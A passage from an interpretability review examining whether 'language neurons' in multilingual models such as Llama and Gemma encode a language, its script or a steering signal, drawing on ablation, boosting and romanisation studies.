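Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, added a language's average activation to each neuron's current value instead of replacing that value with the average, which preserves the variation between words. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to force the answers into every other language. With the largest sets of neurons, adding the average succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 32.8% for replacement. Switching off the neurons for the question's language as well raised the rates to 55.4% and 42.8%, respectively.

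Boosting the language of the task usually improved translation and other tasks, as Rahmanisa and colleagues also found. But boosting a different language helped slightly or made no difference for most pairs, and did harm less often. One reason could be that Gurgurov and colleagues added an average to the original activation, whereas Rahmanisa and colleagues replaced it with a maximum.

Gurgurov and colleagues also asked Llama 70 questions in English while suppressing languages one after another. Without its English neurons, the model switched to Spanish, French and, in a few cases, Russian. When they also suppressed French, it answered mainly in Russian. After they had suppressed Arabic and most of the major European languages, it began answering in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers were still in English at every stage.

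LAPE found at most 151 English neurons in this model, far too few to store English. Setting them to zero didn't make the model switch away from English. That required setting them to −1, well below anything Llama's activation function can produce. This subtracts the neurons' output vectors from the residual stream instead of just removing their contribution, so the model may have switched because the subtraction made English tokens less likely. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model normally needs these neurons to write English.

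### Why a switch suggests a signal, and why it may not

A correct, fluent answer in English after the Chinese neurons are removed suggests that the content was still available and that the model had changed its choice of language. If the removal had only deleted Chinese vocabulary and grammar, we might expect broken Chinese.

The reply is that losing vocabulary can also change the language, because words from all languages compete for the next position. Suppose that a French sentence calls for "chien" ("dog"). The model gives "chien" a logit of 6, the English "dog" 4 and the wrong French word "chat" ("cat") 2. Ignoring all other words, compare two kinds of damage. One removes a general boost of 3 from both French words, and the other removes the knowledge that favours "chien", lowering its logit to 2:

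| What the model loses | "chien" | "chat" | "dog" | Odds of "chien" against "chat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 55 to 1 |
| The general boost to French | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 55 to 1 |
| The knowledge that favours "chien" | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1 to 1 |

After ablation, the model writes "dog" instead of "chien" whether it has lost the French word or has only become less likely to write in French. If this happens throughout a sentence, the result is English with the meaning intact. A switch to English after ablation therefore doesn't show that the model's French survived.

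The neurons' positions make this reply plausible. Tang and colleagues counted about 29% of the largest LLaMA-2's Chinese neurons in its last four layers. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for late neurons whose output moves the residual stream towards the average for sentences in a given language. In LLaMA-3 8B, most were in the final layer, where they can affect the next token only directly, not through later layers.

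Moving the residual stream towards a language's average could still favour that language without choosing particular words. Other results suggest that a small set of components can have this effect. Harrasse and colleagues suppressed one language and substituted another by changing a few of the late features that are active on most of a language's tokens. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing just 100 late neurons reduces unintended language switches while preserving output quality.

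The reply is also less convincing for boosting than for removal. If a nearly constant boost produces a coherent Indonesian answer or a French translation, it must rely on words the model can already produce. But this shows only what the neurons can do when researchers hold them at a high value. In normal use, their activations may also vary in ways that help choose between words.

### Telling the two explanations apart

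Researchers could test this by ablating the French neurons and then preventing the model from writing words in other languages. In the example above, a model that had lost only the general boost would choose "chien" over "chat" 98% of the time, while one that had lost the word itself would do no better than chance. Chinese or Korean would be easier to test than French, because French shares many tokens with English. If the model wrote badly, researchers would also have to repeat the test with the neurons set to their French average, for the same reason as in the earlier grammar test.

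Another test would boost the neurons while holding all later layers at their saved activations, as Quirke and colleagues did for the German neuron. If the next word still changed from English to French, the neurons would be directly raising the probability of French words. If the change disappeared, it must depend on how later layers respond to the neurons.

Rahmanisa and colleagues boosted the language neurons in one layer at a time in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The shift between languages was largest when they boosted the 19th of 26 layers and weaker when they boosted the last. This may be because seven layers after the 19th can still respond to the signal, but the layers also contain different numbers of language neurons, which could produce the same pattern.

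## Whether the neurons respond to a language or to its script

A neuron that is active mainly on Hindi text may respond to Devanagari, the script in which people usually write Hindi, rather than to Hindi vocabulary or grammar. Such a neuron would stay inactive on the same words in Latin letters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by converting text to Latin letters and selecting the language neurons again. In a second test, they shuffled the words of each sentence, which disrupts the grammar without changing the letters.

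### How much the selected neurons change

Verma and colleagues studied Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. For the script test, they used text in 11 languages, including Hindi, Marathi, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and English. The text came from FLORES+, which contains professional translations of the same sentences into many languages. They used a program to convert the non-Latin texts to Latin letters, once with diacritics (marks that show details of pronunciation) and once without. They then applied LAPE separately to the original text and to each romanised version to select both neurons and sparse-autoencoder features.

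They compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The value is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 40 have a similarity of 40/160, or 0.25. The table converts the approximate results in the same way:

| Change to the text | Jaccard similarity | Neurons shared by two sets of 100 |
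|---|---|---|
| Latin letters, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.11 | 20 |
| Latin letters, Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 40 |
| Shuffled words, average | 0.60 | 75 |
| Shuffled words, languages with distinctive scripts | Often above 0.70 | More than 82 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters shared very few language neurons. Removing just the diacritics replaced most of the set. Romanised text had near-zero overlap with English, so it wasn't activating the English neurons instead.

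Verma and colleagues emphasise that the separation persists in larger models, but it was less complete in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 1-billion-parameter one. A similarity of 0.25 is far above chance, since two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's neurons would have a similarity of about 0.005.

Part of the change comes from the selection rule. If a neuron must be active on at least half of a language's tokens, one that is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in Devanagari and 45% in Latin letters drops out when the text is romanised, even though it responds to both. LAPE also depends on the other languages in the comparison, which were in Latin letters too in the romanised runs. As a result, some English neurons qualify only in the original run, even though the English text is the same in every run. These neurons may respond to Latin letters in general, which distinguish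 English and Spanish from the other languages only when those languages are in their own scripts.

Shuffling had much less effect, particularly on Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so if the program split sentences at spaces, shuffling would have left them almost unchanged. That can't explain the results for Korean or Russian, which use spaces.

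The shuffling result suggests that most language neurons can become active without grammatical sentences, but it doesn't show whether they store anything. Shuffling leaves the words intact, so a neuron that detects Devanagari would still be active, and so would one that stores how a particular Hindi word continues. In the toy case from the first section, both D and S would still be active on shuffled German.

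### Removing the neurons that survive each change

Verma and colleagues divided each language's neurons into those that still qualified after the change and those that qualified only on the original text. They then removed each group from all layers at once, measured the effect on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences per language, and compared it with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.

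For the shuffling groups, they set the neurons to zero. The table gives perplexity after the ablation divided by perplexity before it, with the result for random neurons in brackets:

| Model and text | Neurons that survive shuffling | Neurons that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 1.08 (0.95) |
| Llama-3-8B, Hindi | 4.35 (1.02) | 0.86 (1.02) |
| Llama-3-8B, Chinese | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.98) |
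| Llama-3-8B, English | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.83 (0.99) |
| Gemma-2-2B, English | 3.05 (0.31) | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Chinese | 0.84 (0.15) | 0.08 (3.15) |

For the script groups, they replaced the neurons' activations on Hindi text with their averages on English, and the other way round:

| Model and text | Neurons that qualify in both scripts | Neurons that qualify only in the native script |
|---|---|---|
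| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B, Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B, English | 0.90 | 5.21 |

Verma and colleagues conclude in their abstract that text generation is most sensitive to units that still qualify when the text's form changes. This holds for the shuffling groups on Hindi. But in the two Llama models, the neurons that qualify in both scripts made little difference, and in the appendix they conclude that script-related neurons matter most.

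The sizes of the groups may explain some of the contrast. If 75 of 100 neurons survive shuffling, the surviving group is three times as large as the rest, whereas if only 20 survive the change of script, it is a quarter as large. But size probably doesn't explain all of it, because the ratios of 2.79 and 1.08 for Hindi in Llama-3.2-1B correspond to roughly 1.03 and 0.08 nats, a much larger gap than we would expect from size alone.

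Replacing the neurons' values with English ones raised perplexity for Hindi 7.74-fold in Llama-3-8B but lowered it in the two smaller models. Verma and colleagues attribute the drop in Llama-3.2-1B to the model switching to English, which it predicts more easily, and the rise in Llama-3-8B to switches into languages such as Bengali. The first explanation works only if they measured perplexity on the model's own output, because a shift towards English should raise the loss on a fixed Hindi text. Even a genuine rise would combine the effect of losing the original information with the effect of inserting false information.

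The underlying perplexities are also implausibly high. For English in Llama-3.2-1B, the ratios and absolute changes in both experiments imply that the intact model had a perplexity of about 2,350, or a loss of 7.8 nats, compared with 1.89 for the intact Mistral 7B mentioned earlier. In Gemma, removing one random set of neurons cut the perplexity on Chinese to 15% of its original value, while removing another tripled it. These ratios are therefore weak evidence about how much any group of neurons matters.

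#### Words that change script halfway through

The text the models wrote is more informative. After Verma and colleagues removed the Hindi neurons that survive shuffling, Llama-3.2-1B switched scripts within words. It began "kirayedar", the Hindi word for a tenant, in Devanagari, continued with the Latin letters "edar" and finished in Devanagari. Gemma-2-2B wrote "malaria" with a Devanagari beginning and the Latin ending "ria". In Chinese, it began the name Stanford in Chinese characters and ended it with "ford". Removing random neurons or those that don't survive shuffling did not produce such mixtures.

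The models had evidently not forgotten these words, since they continued them correctly in the wrong alphabet. This and the drift into Traditional characters that Tang and colleagues observed both look like damage to the choice of script. Verma and colleagues infer that the neurons aren't responsible for syntax, because Gemma's output remained fluent. They judged this by reading examples, not with a grammar test, and some of the Llama outputs were less fluent. One repeated a mixed-script word followed by "DNA", and several others switched to English entirely.

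### When damage to Hindi is damage to Devanagari

If a model's Hindi neurons mainly respond to Devanagari, ablating them may raise the loss on Hindi text only because the model becomes worse at predicting that script. As in the earlier example with Chinese tokens, the model could still choose among Hindi words as well as before. If ablation simply cut the probability of every Devanagari token to an eighth, perplexity on Hindi would rise eightfold.

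The way models split text into tokens could add to this. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, note that newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's break Devanagari into pieces as small as single bytes. A character can take several bytes, so some of the loss on Hindi text comes from predicting the rest of a character, which requires knowing how computers encode the script but not any Hindi. A neuron that stores only this information could still have a large effect on the loss.

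LAPE can select neurons for a language that the model was never meant to learn. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied it to ParsBERT, a model trained on Persian. The method found many neurons for Japanese, some for Hindi and Russian, and few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. The Japanese neurons may respond to unfamiliar characters, or to the placeholder that models of this type substitute for characters outside their vocabulary, since they are unlikely to hold knowledge of Japanese.

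### Different languages in the same script

Script can't be the whole explanation, because French, Spanish and German use almost the same letters and still have separate neurons. In the Llama-3.1-8B ablations described earlier, removing French or Spanish neurons mostly damaged the target language.

Closely related languages share many more neurons. In the same model, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons common to Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's set. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.61, compared with the 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found for one language in two scripts in a similar model. Different languages with similar spelling can therefore share more neurons than one language written in two scripts. But about a quarter of the Swedish neurons are not Danish neurons, so they respond to something more specific than Latin letters.

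Rahmanisa and colleagues found that Vietnamese shares a moderate number of neurons with Thai in the SeaLLMs model, and they suggest regional or historical ties between the languages as a reason. Script is also unlikely to explain this overlap, since Vietnamese uses Latin letters and Thai doesn't.

Many language neurons plausibly respond to specific tokens that are common in a language, which would explain these results. If only one or two of the languages compared use a script, its characters are enough to identify the language, but neurons that distinguish languages with the same script must respond to spellings, words or endings. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes Bulgarian features in Llama 3.2 1B that range from letters to clauses. Features in the first layers respond to single Cyrillic letters and common suffixes, those in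 the middle layers to stems, prefixes and function words, and those in the last layers to larger constructions such as clauses and comparatives.

These descriptions rely on labels for what activates each feature, and such labels can be unreliable. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested automatic labels on features that respond to the same meaning in English and Russian. The features failed to respond to the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as they failed to respond to a rewording in English.

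### Why romanised text may exaggerate the difference

Karne also objects that romanising a language changes more than its script. Romanised text is largely synthetic and rare in training, so a model may process it differently because it is unfamiliar.

To check that the models still understood romanised text, Verma and colleagues had them translate it into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how close in meaning a translation is to a reference. In Llama-3-8B, romanisation lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, but from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the neuron sets for Hindi in the two scripts barely overlapped, the Hindi score fell from 0.58 to 0.14. The test supports their argument for Russian. For Hindi in the smallest model, the neurons may have changed because the model could hardly understand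 the text.

Serbian allows a fairer comparison, because people regularly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Karne compared the sparse-autoencoder features that are active at the end of 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B:

| What changes between the two texts | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording (an English sentence and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
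| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |

Changing the script therefore mattered less than changing the language. In Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), the earlier and smaller study, the similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

Karne counted all active features, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only language-selective ones, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. In the larger study, about 10 to 20 features were typically active at a time. If 15 are active on each version of a sentence, a similarity of 0.73 means that the versions share about 13, and the other two in each could be specific to the script.

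*The Latin Substrate* provides separate evidence that a model can change script without changing the content. It tested Hindi and Arabic, which people often type in Latin letters. At every step, the researchers replaced the output of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their output on the same prompt in Devanagari. The model's answers switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 Hindi prompts. Heads found using Hindi or Arabic also changed the script in most of the other languages tested, such as Russian and Greek. Part of the mechanism for choosing a script therefore isn't specific to one language, although language neurons in the feed-forward layers may supply the signal that these heads use.

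### A loss test with one language in two scripts

A direct test would select neurons on Serbian in Cyrillic, remove them and measure the loss on the same sentences in both scripts, as well as on Russian. Three simple possibilities lead to different results:

| What the neurons respond to | Loss on Serbian in Cyrillic | Loss on Serbian in Latin letters | Loss on Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic letters | Rises | Little change | Rises |
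| Serbian in either script | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Serbian words as spelled in Cyrillic | Rises | Little change | Little change |

Researchers comparing the same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic letters would need to use the total loss per sentence, because the two versions split into different numbers of tokens. If the sentence has 25 tokens in Latin letters and 40 in Cyrillic, and ablation raises the total loss by 20 nats in both, the rise per token is 0.8 nats in Latin letters and 0.5 in Cyrillic.

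No published study appears to have run this test. Verma and colleagues removed neurons but did not report the loss on romanised text. Karne measured only which features were active and left ablation to future work. *The Latin Substrate* measured which script the model wrote, not how well it predicted a given text.

If ablating the neurons raised the loss on Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script, that would rule out their responding only to letters, but they could still either store knowledge of Serbian or signal that the text is Serbian. Holding them at their average activation on Serbian text, as proposed earlier, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the loss rose only on Cyrillic Serbian, the neurons could either detect Cyrillic text or store its continuations, since both kinds of neuron would be inactive on Latin text.
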